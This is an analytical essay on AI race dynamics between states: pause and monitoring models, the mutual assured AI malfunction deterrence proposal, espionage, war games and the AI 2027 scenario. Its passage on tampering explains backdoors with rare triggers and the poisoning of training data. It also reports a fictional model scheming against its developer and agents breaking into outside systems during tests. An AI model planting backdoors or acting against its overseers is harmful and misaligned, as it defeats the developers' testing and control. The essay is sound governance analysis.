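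Even when both states meet this condition, they may race, because each will pause only if it expects the other to. When the winner takes all, C would have to reach about 8.9 for a state to pause while an equally capable rival races. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other to pause. If one state is well ahead, it may pause out of caution while the other keeps racing.

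The general finding is that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. Roussel and colleagues say this agrees with Armstrong's model and with a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager on international technology races.

The definition of W already includes spill-overs, the benefits that reach the loser, and theft would be an effective way for the loser to get them. This suggests that weak security lowers W and so helps a pause. But uncertainty also helps a pause, and spying can remove it. A state that learns from its spies that a rival's method works will be more confident that superintelligence is possible. Suppose that at first W is 1 and σ is 0.2, so that equally capable states would join a pause at C = 0.76. If theft reduces W to 0.7 and spying reduces σ to 0.1, the threshold becomes 0.81, so the two effects almost cancel out.

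The model also assumes that the race stops as soon as one state has superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a loser might keep developing its own, which would change both the strategy and the risk. This matters for theft because a thief who runs or modifies a stolen system creates another risk of losing control. Weak security could therefore make a pause easier to agree on but more dangerous if it fails.

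It is hard to tell whether governments are near these thresholds. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the creation of AI safety institutes. These show growing concern, but a government can set up a safety institute and still think coming second would be worse than a 15 percent risk.

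### Knowing whether a rival has stopped

A state that has agreed to stop also needs to know whether its rival has really stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that each keep improving their technology until they choose to stop for good. They say the model may also apply to the United States and China. Each company's profit grows with its own technology and shrinks as its rival's improves. As long as either company is still developing, a disaster could end both companies' profits, and this risk may grow as the technology advances.

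If each company can see immediately when the other stops, both will have stopped by the time the disaster risk per unit of time equals the percentage gain in profit from going further. A company can safely stop at that point because it knows its rival will see this and stop too.

Delay changes the calculation. A company that stops first falls further behind until its rival notices, and the risk of disaster continues in the meantime. Suppose news of a stop arrives at a rate ω, so that it takes 1/ω on average. Suppose also that profit is exp(αx − βy), where x is the company's own technology and y is its rival's. With a constant disaster risk λ and a discount rate r, the critical rate of news is

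ω* = rα/(λ − α + β).

If news travels more slowly than this, the companies may both race until disaster strikes or both stop, because neither gains by choosing differently from the other. If news travels faster than ω*, an endless race is no longer possible, but each company would still prefer to stop second, so both hold out in a war of attrition. Faster news shortens the wait because the company that stops second has less time to get ahead.

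In Fudenberg and Koh's example, r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, so ω* is 1/15. News could take up to 15 units of time on average without making an endless race possible, even though a disaster would be expected after only one unit of racing. With these numbers, two companies that trust each other to be rational could avoid an endless race even with very poor monitoring.

Distrust is more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh next consider that a rival might never stop. If both companies think this likely enough, they always race until disaster strikes. With somewhat more trust, they can agree to stop on the same date, but each is then tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Faster news about the rival strengthens this temptation because checking takes less time.

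Better monitoring can therefore make cooperation harder until it becomes fast enough to help. With the same numbers, suppose each company thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. They can still stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, each company is too tempted to wait and check whether its rival has stopped, so the agreement fails. Below about 0.6 units, a company gains by stopping first, because a rational rival will soon follow.

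One inference is that spies can act as monitors, so shutting them out may also make it harder for a rival government to believe that a developer has stopped. The prospect of theft could also make monitoring less critical. If copying reduced both the gain from a company's own progress (α) and the loss from its rival's (β) by 0.1, ω* would fall from 1/15 to about 1/19, and the companies could tolerate slower news. But the middle case suggests that a bit more spying doesn't always help.

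### Capabilities hidden inside a company

Real developers can slow down and speed up again, and they often have better models in-house than the ones they sell. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published two months later, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow for both. In their model, two companies each choose how fast to develop, from 0 to 1 (the maximum), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is a risk of disaster only when the more advanced company is ahead of safety research. The companies can race at full speed or "pace", which means keeping level with safety research.

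The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant level of risk at which an all-out race would be worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. As before, α measures how much a company gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's.

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race and cannot settle into pacing.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
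- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and an all-out race is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1. If the speed of safety research, g, rises to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and much smaller risks are enough to restrain the companies. Companies that care more about future profits are also more willing to pace.

These results assume that each company sees the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay L between when a company develops a model internally and when it releases it. A company that secretly switches from pacing to racing can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out. It keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

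If the risk is low, pacing fails even with a very short delay. If it is high enough, pacing can survive any delay, because neither company wants to get ahead of safety research. At levels in between, pacing survives only if the delay L is below some limit, which is sensitive to the risk. With the same α, β and g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk whenever capability is ahead of safety, raising that risk from 0.6 to 0.8 roughly quadruples the limit.

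Security tends to lengthen this delay, because hiding unreleased models from thieves usually hides them from rivals too. The longer delay could make a promise to slow down fail even if the developer is keeping it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to report on unreleased models, which would shorten the delay without exposing the weights.

The mathematical model probably understates the danger of secrecy, because it assumes that an AI model creates no risk until its developer releases it. But in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during internal tests. An unreleased AI model can also speed up its developer's research, so a secret lead might keep growing instead of staying at (1 − g)L.

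### Which information is dangerous

Knowing more about a rival usually makes the outcome worse in Armstrong's model, but it usually makes restraint easier in the two models by Fudenberg and Koh. These results are compatible because the players have different information and can do different things with it. Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice. A leader that discovers a close rival has a reason to cut its precautions and no later chance to respond to what the rival does. In the other two models, companies learn whether a rival has continued to hold back, and they can respond by racing if it hasn't.

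A spy inside a developer's network would learn about both the developer's conduct and its progress. The net effect probably depends on when the spying happens. Early in a race, or during a pause, a state has time to respond to a rival's conduct, so evidence about that conduct is valuable. In the last months before AGI, a state that learned its rival was just behind might see no use in threats about the future and hurry instead.

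Spying may also add more to what a state knows about its rival's conduct than to what it knows about their relative strength. Anyone can test the models that American and Chinese developers release, and such tests already give a rough idea of who is ahead. But they don't show how capable the unreleased models are, or whether a developer that claims to be holding back really is. If spies mostly reveal conduct, shutting them out mainly deprives the rival of the kind of information that supports restraint.

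### A race played for money

The models assume that players calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested what people do when they play a simple race online. The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, each chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more money. A game lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending it. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units of game money, and tied players shared it.

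Only the winner of the race risked a setback, which wiped out all of that player's earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Under these rules, a player can gain by cheating a little. In a nine-round game, two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and, with a maximum risk of 60 percent, can expect about 103 units. The other gets less than 9. If both play Unsafe throughout, each can expect only about 27.

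The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent, but they found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how safely they played. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. The statistical results indicate that this group played Unsafe more often, although one figure caption gives the opposite direction.

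The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their opponents. For a participant who had just played Safe and was in an average position in the race, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had played Unsafe in the previous round as if the opponent had played Safe. This result comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers decided on after their predictions had failed.

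The evidence for the effect in the title is much weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead reduced a player's odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. The pattern also seems to reverse among participants who had just played Unsafe, who were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again when they were further ahead. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the idea that being behind makes a state reckless.

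The researchers also built a model of competition between simple strategies, such as always playing Safe or copying the opponent's last move. The model reproduced the broad differences between the groups, but the researchers chose the strategies after seeing how people had played, so the fit does not independently confirm the model.

Paid games are a poor guide to how often states would take risks, because the stakes are small and the players have no advisers, no army and no voters to answer to. About 44 percent of the players in the main analysis came from South Africa. The rules also leave out the main danger, which is that losing control of an AGI could hurt both sides. In the game, a setback hurt only the winner, so states ought to be more cautious than the players were.

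Imitation is more likely to carry over to states, because it depends less on the size of the stakes and because arms races have often involved one side matching the other. If it does, spies' reports about a rival's safety work could matter as much as anything they steal. A government that learned its rival was skipping tests might skip its own, while one that saw its rival testing carefully might feel less pressure to hurry. The experiment cannot show this directly, because every player could always see the other's moves and progress, and nobody could hide or steal anything.

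## Sabotage as a deterrent, and what better security does to it

In these models, a player can respond to a rival's progress only by changing how fast or how carefully it works. A real state could also damage the rival's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of such damage could keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

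### Why a state might hold back

MAIM is meant to deter a bid for dominance, meaning a project that could give one state superintelligence well before any other. Under MAIM, states would not sabotage ordinary commercial AI.

1. A state starts such a project.
2. Its rivals fear that the project will succeed and let the state dominate them. They also fear that the state will lose control of its AI, which could harm everyone.
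3. The rivals can disable the project at a much lower cost than they would suffer from either outcome.
4. The state foresees this, so it slows down or never starts.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether a country only months ahead could gain a decisive advantage, and whether rival leaders would have the foresight to act against it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems do all the research themselves, which they call an intelligence recursion. They add that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it even when much less is at stake. This is good evidence that states will have the means to attack, but leaders would still have to decide to use them.

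Under MAIM, states attack a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it might as well try. David Abecassis, who wrote *Refining MAIM* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also thinks the threatened loss is too small to deter a state.

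An example with invented numbers shows how serious this objection is. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 5, and rivals would destroy the project with probability p. Racing is then worth 100(1 − p) − 5 and giving up is worth 0, so the state races unless p is above 95 percent. If the rivals would also do further damage worth 100, racing is worth 100(1 − p) − 100p − 5, and the state gives up once p is above 47.5 percent. The threat of losing the project therefore deters the state only if sabotage is almost certain to work. Better security lowers p, so rivals have to threaten more than the loss of the project to deter the state.

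Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if it does not stop the project. Rivals could reserve their heaviest attacks for the riskiest methods, above all an intelligence recursion, to push the state towards safer ones. The state would also have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. This is more plausible than the original claim that the threat would produce a stalemate, but it is also much weaker, because the race would continue, though more slowly and somewhat more safely.

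### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions.

1. **Espionage.** Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or recruited employees tamper with the weights, the training data or the chip factories, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** Hackers disable a data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
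4. **Physical attacks.** Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centre.
5. **Wider conflict.** The attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Sabotage less severe than physical attack, such as a cyberattack, gives a frightened government options short of war. Hendrycks and colleagues regard physical attack as a last resort and want states to develop better cyberattacks so that they are less likely to need it.

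They don't expect deterrence to remain stable without effort. Each side has to know the escalation ladder and believe that the other is ready to use it, or it may mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. States should build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people. States also need to distinguish a data centre used in a bid for dominance from one that merely runs a chatbot. They must keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists and reckless governments, which may not respond to threats as the great powers would.

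Barnett and Scher (2025) add in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a state must be able to detect dangerous work and respond to it before its rival can break out, meaning advance in secret beyond the level other states will tolerate. If the state needs three months to notice the work and one more to decide and attack, deterrence fails against any project that can break out in less than four. Abecassis fears that an intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put this at months to years.

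To remain a deterrent, sabotage also has to keep working. Barnett and Scher ask whether states would run out of ways to sabotage each other, since each attack reveals a weakness that the victim can fix. Even if the victim fixed nothing, a saboteur with an 80 percent chance of success each time would have only a 33 percent chance of stopping five attempts in a row (0.8⁵).

### Keeping out terrorists but not states

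MAIM depends on rival states being able to sabotage each other's AI projects, but Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep model weights away from terrorists. They therefore propose security that would stop terrorists but not a superpower. Barnett and Scher likewise describe security that stops non-state thieves but still lets governments watch and sabotage each other's projects.

This is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below that level, so they may already be close to what MAIM requires without intending to be.

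It would be difficult to keep defences strong enough to stop terrorists but weak enough to let states in. AI is giving small groups some of the abilities of state hackers, so a defence that keeps out terrorists this year may not do so next year. A developer that strengthens its defences to keep up may also shut out some states. A spy who can alter a model's weights can often copy them too, so leaving a project open to covert sabotage also leaves it open to theft. A state that stole the weights might then guard its copy badly and let it reach terrorists.

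However, many forms of sabotage do not require access to the weights.

| Attack | What the attacker must reach | Does strict protection of weights prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | The computers that store or run the model | Mostly |
| Altering the weights | The same computers, with permission to make changes | Mostly |
| Poisoning training data | The developer's data, or public websites it collects from | Only partly |
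| Cutting power or cooling | Control systems, often at another company | Hardly at all |
| Blocking the supply of chips | Factories or shipments, often abroad | No |
| Missile strike | The data centre itself | No |

A developer could therefore guard its weights closely and still be vulnerable to sabotage. In this limited sense, the same defences could keep terrorists from stealing a model while leaving rival states able to stop its development. But strict protection prevents much of the espionage and covert sabotage that are rivals' mildest options, and leaves them the more violent attacks.

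### When only missiles are left

The main security objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that states could lose the less escalatory ways to stop a rival's AI project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect important AI projects to become much harder to attack covertly. A developer could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in its software, and better surveillance could make it harder to plant an agent among the staff. If cyberattacks and other sabotage no longer worked, deterrence would depend entirely on missiles.

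Deterrence would be much less stable if better security ruled out quiet forms of sabotage. Suppose one government starts hiding its most advanced work, and the other wrongly concludes that a particular data centre is training a dangerous model. With no quieter way to stop the training, the second government might fire missiles at the building and risk a nuclear war.

Deterrence could become unstable well before projects are completely secure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this may happen once a single important rival can no longer sabotage a project, or once all rivals can do only minor damage. Cyberattacks may already be weaker than MAIM assumes, since few have had a very large effect, even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces.

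Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge a version of this danger. They say a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They advise against hardening projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They also doubt that full protection is possible soon, because the largest data centres produce too much heat to be easily buried, and a developer that tried to defend against everything would fall behind its competitors.

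This advice is hard to follow because good security looks much the same whatever its purpose. Strict access controls meant to keep out criminals also keep out foreign spies, so Beijing might interpret what Washington considers an ordinary precaution as preparation for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat tighter security as evidence of hostile intent if the state also refused to negotiate or accept any transparency. That is a fairer test than tighter security alone, but a government might refuse inspection because it feared that the inspectors would steal its technology.

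Karl Mueller reaches almost the opposite conclusion in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He lists protecting and concealing AGI facilities among the ways to prevent an attack, because a government is less likely to attack if it expects to fail. His argument works if the defences make every kind of attack look futile. But protecting a network doesn't stop a missile, and it may take years to build a data centre that can survive one. The dangerous period is likely to come in between, when covert sabotage has become difficult and physical attack is still easy.

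A threatened state could also respond by rushing to launch its own AGI. An essay for the Lowy Institute warns that a winner-takes-all race gives each side a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI before the other does. The threat of missiles could add to that pressure, since a government that expected an attack next month might switch on a model it would otherwise have tested for a year.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum qualify their objection. Nobody knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, so projects may never become as secure as the two imagine. They also think that racing would increase the risk of nuclear war, and they can't say whether deterrence would be more dangerous than racing. Deterrence might at least buy time for safety research. They conclude that MAIM deserves further study, particularly if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance seemed close.

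They expect any such deterrence to be temporary, though. Better methods and chips steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given level of AI, and developers may learn to spread training over many smaller sites. The large data centres that now make good targets would eventually matter less.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under both mutual sabotage and an American national project to win the AI race. But they rate the risk of losing control of AI as lower under mutual sabotage, medium rather than high, because fear of sabotage would slow development.

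### Knowing when a rival is close

A state that can sabotage a project still has to know when to do it. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments could easily raise a false alarm or miss a real threat. American intelligence might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that China was close to superintelligence. It might also miss a new kind of model that had brought China close.

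A government that greatly fears the second mistake may attack on weak evidence. Let p be its estimate of the chance that a rival is about to gain dominance, M the harm of failing to stop this, and F the harm of attacking a harmless project. If an attack would work, the government does better by attacking when

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + M).

If missing a real bid for dominance would be nine times as bad as attacking by mistake, the government should attack whenever p, the probability that the rival's project is such a bid, is above 10 percent. Good intelligence would usually push p close to 0 or 1. Poor intelligence leaves it in between, where a government that weighs the two errors this way would attack many harmless projects.

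Arnold gives four reasons to expect poor intelligence.

- Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to count, but progress also comes from new methods. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials in January 2025 because its developers had needed far less hardware than they expected.
- AI may advance in sudden jumps, faster than intelligence agencies can detect and interpret them.
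- Many laboratories do advanced work, some of them at several sites, so there is a great deal to watch.
- Spying can make relations worse, and a spy who is there to observe a project may also steal from it.

The United States and China would not be able to monitor each other's AI development equally well. Arnold thinks American developers are easier to infiltrate, while Chinese ones have close ties to a state that can watch its own people more freely. Chinese companies do publish many of their best models, but not the unfinished work that matters most for MAIM.

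An intelligence recursion would also be a difficult line to monitor, because AI can take over research one task at a time while satellite photographs of the data centre look the same throughout. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. The United States has suggested that it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out where that threshold lies. But a state knows when it is attacking a power grid, whereas its AI research could cross a line that its rival has left vague without the state realising it.

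Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that poor visibility is dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that governments might attack on bad information even without MAIM. But Arnold's objection still counts against MAIM, because a policy of sabotaging dangerous projects gives governments more occasions to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of sabotage will instead lead states to accept outside checks on their projects. The prospects for such checks depend on what rivals can agree to.

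In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps argues that faster and more visible progress towards AGI would be safer. She builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis' account of how one state's efforts to protect itself can alarm another that cannot tell defence from preparation for attack. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, a quicker transition to AGI would shorten the similar period of uncertainty for AI, and AGI might then help governments foresee how a rival would interpret a threat or a blockade.

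But Kreps accepts that a state might prefer secrecy if it hoped to gain an edge. Speed without transparency would make Arnold's problem worse, since intelligence agencies would have less time to understand each new development. Her proposal is therefore more useful as an argument for openness than for speed.

Espionage could supply some of the missing information. Suppose two states are equally advanced, but each thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other is far ahead. Both may speed up, or even consider an attack, because they fear a gap that doesn't exist. Spies who reported the real position would calm them both. During the Cold War, counting the other side's missiles had a similar effect.

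However, the comparison with missiles is seriously flawed, because counting a rival's missiles doesn't give a state more of its own, while a spy who can examine an AI model closely may be able to copy it. Spying could then provide reassurance but also narrow the rival's lead and create a second project to worry about. It also fails to reassure if the spy finds that the rival is far ahead. Espionage therefore reassures most reliably when the two sides are close or the feared project is not very advanced. Better security would remove that reassurance along with the danger of theft.

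### Tampering with a model

Covert sabotage can do more than delay a project. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training is unpredictable even without interference, so if sabotage makes a model worse than expected, its developers may blame a bad choice of data or a software error. A more ambitious attacker could plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that makes the model misbehave only when it receives a particular signal, such as an unusual phrase in a report. The model may pass every test that doesn't include the signal.

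Ordinary testing is a poor way to find such a fault. If one prompt in a million triggers it, a developer that tries 100,000 random prompts still has about a 90 percent chance of missing it (0.999999^100,000 ≈ 0.905). An attacker could choose a much rarer trigger.

A developer that discovers an intrusion has to work out when the tampering began, since any backup made after that date may contain the same fault. If the attacker poisoned the training data, the developer may have to spend months finding the bad examples among billions of others and training the model again. If the developer used the suspect model to write code or prepare data for its successor, that work may need checking too. A false rumour of tampering could force the developer to make the same checks.

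As Fearon suggests, such doubt might make a state less willing to start a war, but it could also make a crisis more dangerous. If a military relied on AI to warn it of attack and then found signs of tampering, it might suspect that its rival was disabling the warning system before a strike, even if the sabotage was intended only to prevent dominance.

Tampering could also harm the saboteur. An attacker who wants to make a model less capable might damage the training that keeps it obedient and leave its other abilities largely intact. The owner would then have a powerful system it could not control, one of the outcomes MAIM is supposed to prevent. Cutting the power to a data centre is cruder but doesn't carry this risk.

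### What Stuxnet delayed

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of AI to Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. The worm changed the speed of centrifuges at Natanz, a uranium enrichment plant in Iran, until some of them broke, while sending normal readings to the operators. Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service around the end of 2009. Security researchers found the worm in June 2010, after it had spread to computers far outside the plant.

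Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. Iran still had its engineers and designs, and it was determined to continue. It replaced the broken machines, its stock of enriched uranium kept growing, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

Stuxnet also shows why it is hard to deter a state with covert sabotage. While the worm stayed secret, the engineers could blame faulty equipment, so Iran had no reason to expect a foreign power to keep stopping its programme. Once the worm became public, Iran could repair the weakness the worm had exploited. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require the victim to know who attacked it, because the risk of disruption is enough. But the victim must at least know that it was attacked, which the best-hidden attacks conceal.

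A similar attack that spoiled an AI training run would probably also leave much intact, since the developer would still have its chips, its researchers and most of its methods. But the delay could matter more than it did in Iran. Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, so a delay of that length could change which country was ahead.

Sabotage did not settle the dispute over Iran's programme. Iran accepted inspections and gave up about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges under a 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers. But the United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran expanded its enrichment again. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including Natanz.

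## What war games, scenarios and atomic espionage suggest

Governments have sabotaged and bombed rivals' nuclear plants, as in Iran, but it is hard to tell when they would do the same to an AGI project. War games and written scenarios are two ways to explore the question. In a war game, people play governments or companies, and a referee decides how their moves turn out. A written scenario follows one possible course of events in detail. Soviet spies' theft of American atomic secrets in the 1940s provides a real case to study.

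### The Intelligence Rising games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had eight to twelve players in four teams. Two teams played the American and Chinese governments, and the other two played technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent.

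Each turn represents about two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research effort among the projects on a chart of possible AI advances. AGI, or a set of AI services about as powerful, is at the top of the chart. Teams choose their moves without seeing the others' moves, and can keep their own secret. The referee then decides what happens, using dice and each team's scores for military strength, political influence, hacking ability and money. A team that builds AGI also rolls dice to find out whether the AGI is safe.

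The referees call the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets "one of the most common things seen in all games", but they give no count. Thefts mattered most near the end, when teams that had neglected security discovered that a rival had stolen what they had spent the game building. Surprisingly often, one side led in AI research and the other in hacking, so the better hackers could take the leader's work. Some succeeded even after the leader's government and companies had pooled their defences.

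Some of these late thefts led to cyber or military attacks, and others led to negotiations. Sometimes nobody responded, and both sides finished their AGI and rolled dice to determine its safety. Letting the follower catch up through theft therefore did not reliably calm the players.

States that had fallen behind used force "in quite a few games", usually to stop the leader from reaching AGI. The attacker was normally a government working with a company from its own country. It might learn of the leader's project from published research or from its own spies. In one example, China and Tencent hack Alphabet, Google's parent company, to halt its project or put themselves in a position to steal the result. A state can therefore pursue both sabotage and theft in the same operation.

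In around a third of the most recent games, competition for chips led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. Growth in hacking ability could be more destabilising than military build-ups, perhaps because hacking teams, unlike armies, can grow in secret.

No team delayed the launch of a finished AGI because of safety concerns, although the referee offered this choice in almost every game. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop AGI jointly, but usually at least one of them cheated.

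### How far the rules produced these results

The designers built some of these results into the game. They gave every team a score for hacking, allowed secret moves and made greater power a way to win. They also made companies outpace any government that did not act early. They made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would take rapid change seriously. The rules also contributed to the cheating on agreements, since the referee could privately ask each party whether it would comply or defect.

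Players are probably also more willing to attack near the end of a session. The game is nearly over once a team has AGI, so players who start a war then do not have to play through the consequences.

The same three people designed the game, refereed it and later interpreted the results. They filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. A fourth researcher, who had not run any of the games, helped them compare what they remembered. The three had exchanged lessons for years, so their agreement does not count as three independent observations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all of this.

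The players were not typical of government officials either. Most groups came through word of mouth among people interested in AI strategy and risk, and about half the games took place in Britain. At least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so. Such players may have acted out arguments they had already read. The referees observed that China took safety at least as seriously as the United States in the games, but this mainly reflects how European and American players imagine China.

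Katzke and Futerman cite these games as evidence that a state losing the race to superintelligence would attack, and write that the games "regularly" ended in such conflict. The evidence doesn't support a claim that precise. The games show that people who understand the situation can see attacking as a natural move, but they don't show how often a government would attack.

The 43 games included no comparison in which only the leader's security changed. A better test would be to run the same game many times and change only how well the leader protects its models. If followers attacked more often when theft was harder, this would support the argument that good security can provoke an attack.

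### The theft in AI 2027

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario about two invented companies, the American leader OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent. They ran tabletop exercises while working on it, but the scenario is a single story, not a record of those games.

In mid-2026 Chinese leaders consider stealing OpenBrain's weights. They expect to succeed only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security, so they have to decide whether to act now or wait for a better model. A state that could already steal a real developer's model might also be saving its best methods for a more valuable one, so a lack of known thefts is not much reassurance.

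The scenario then links the theft to a loss of caution in six steps.

1. In January 2027, OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that triples the speed of its research into better methods. The company doesn't release it, but Chinese spies on its staff know what it can do.
2. In February, China steals Agent-2. An AI system that monitors network traffic notices an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House.
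3. The government adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team. It later requires security clearances, and some foreigners and people sympathetic to AI safety lose their access or their jobs.
4. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do little damage because China has cut its main AI site off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.
5. By August, the Pentagon is planning possible attacks on Chinese data centres, and Chinese officials are discussing action against Taiwan. China shows interest in an arms control treaty, but gets nowhere with American diplomats.
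6. In September, safety researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. They want to stop using it. Others reply that DeepCent is only two months behind.

The reply to the safety researchers is weaker than it sounds. DeepCent is where OpenBrain was two months earlier, but it advances at about half the speed, mainly because it has fewer chips, so it would need about four months to reach OpenBrain's present level. OpenBrain could therefore pause for two or three months and still be ahead, unless China stole Agent-4 as well.

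Tighter security also causes harm in the scenario. The government's measures push out people who might have raised the alarm about Agent-4, partly because officials fear that these people would talk to the press. OpenBrain also puts Agent-4 in charge of its computer security, despite having reason to distrust the model, because Agent-4 is an extremely good hacker and the company fears theft by Chinese intruders.

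### What the authors argued for and what they assumed

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives detailed reasons for expecting a theft. It adapts the RAND scale by adding a time limit. To reach a given level, a developer must have a 95 percent chance of preventing the corresponding class of attacker from stealing its weights within two months. Dean expected leading American companies to reach level 3 in 2026 and level 5 about a year after the theft, with a great deal of government help. The ratings that the Financial Times reported for OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 are close to his forecast for that year.

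Dean also polled security professionals anonymously at workshops on AI security. They largely agreed that a state would steal an advanced American model before 2030. However, people who attend such workshops may worry about theft more than other experts do.

Dean considers algorithmic secrets much harder to protect than model weights, because a thief may need only a kilobyte of text a month, compared with about two terabytes for the weights. He calls this about a millionfold difference, but his figures give a factor of two billion. Either way, limits on data transfer would do little to protect the secrets.

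His estimate of the number of spies comes partly from atomic history. He assumes that about 0.5 percent of the staff with access to the most important secrets are passing them to China, which he says roughly matches the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project. If 200 employees have that access, the chance that at least one is a spy is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The scenario is therefore not entirely independent of the historical case.

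The political steps after the theft rest more on judgements about whether American retaliation would work, whether China would steal a second model, and whether either side would offer a serious deal. If the retaliation had badly damaged DeepCent, for example, OpenBrain would have had more time to investigate Agent-4. A sequence of events can be unlikely even when each step is plausible. If five steps each had a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have only about a 17 percent chance. AI 2027 says that its authors are not particularly attached to this course of events and that their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026.

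The scenario may also overstate what China could do with a stolen model. In the scenario, American companies have 70 percent of the world's AI computing power in August 2027 and China has 10 percent, a ratio of seven to one. 80,000 Hours estimated a ratio of about 16 to one for 2026. A real thief might therefore fall behind again faster than DeepCent does, although smuggled and rented chips make China's total uncertain.

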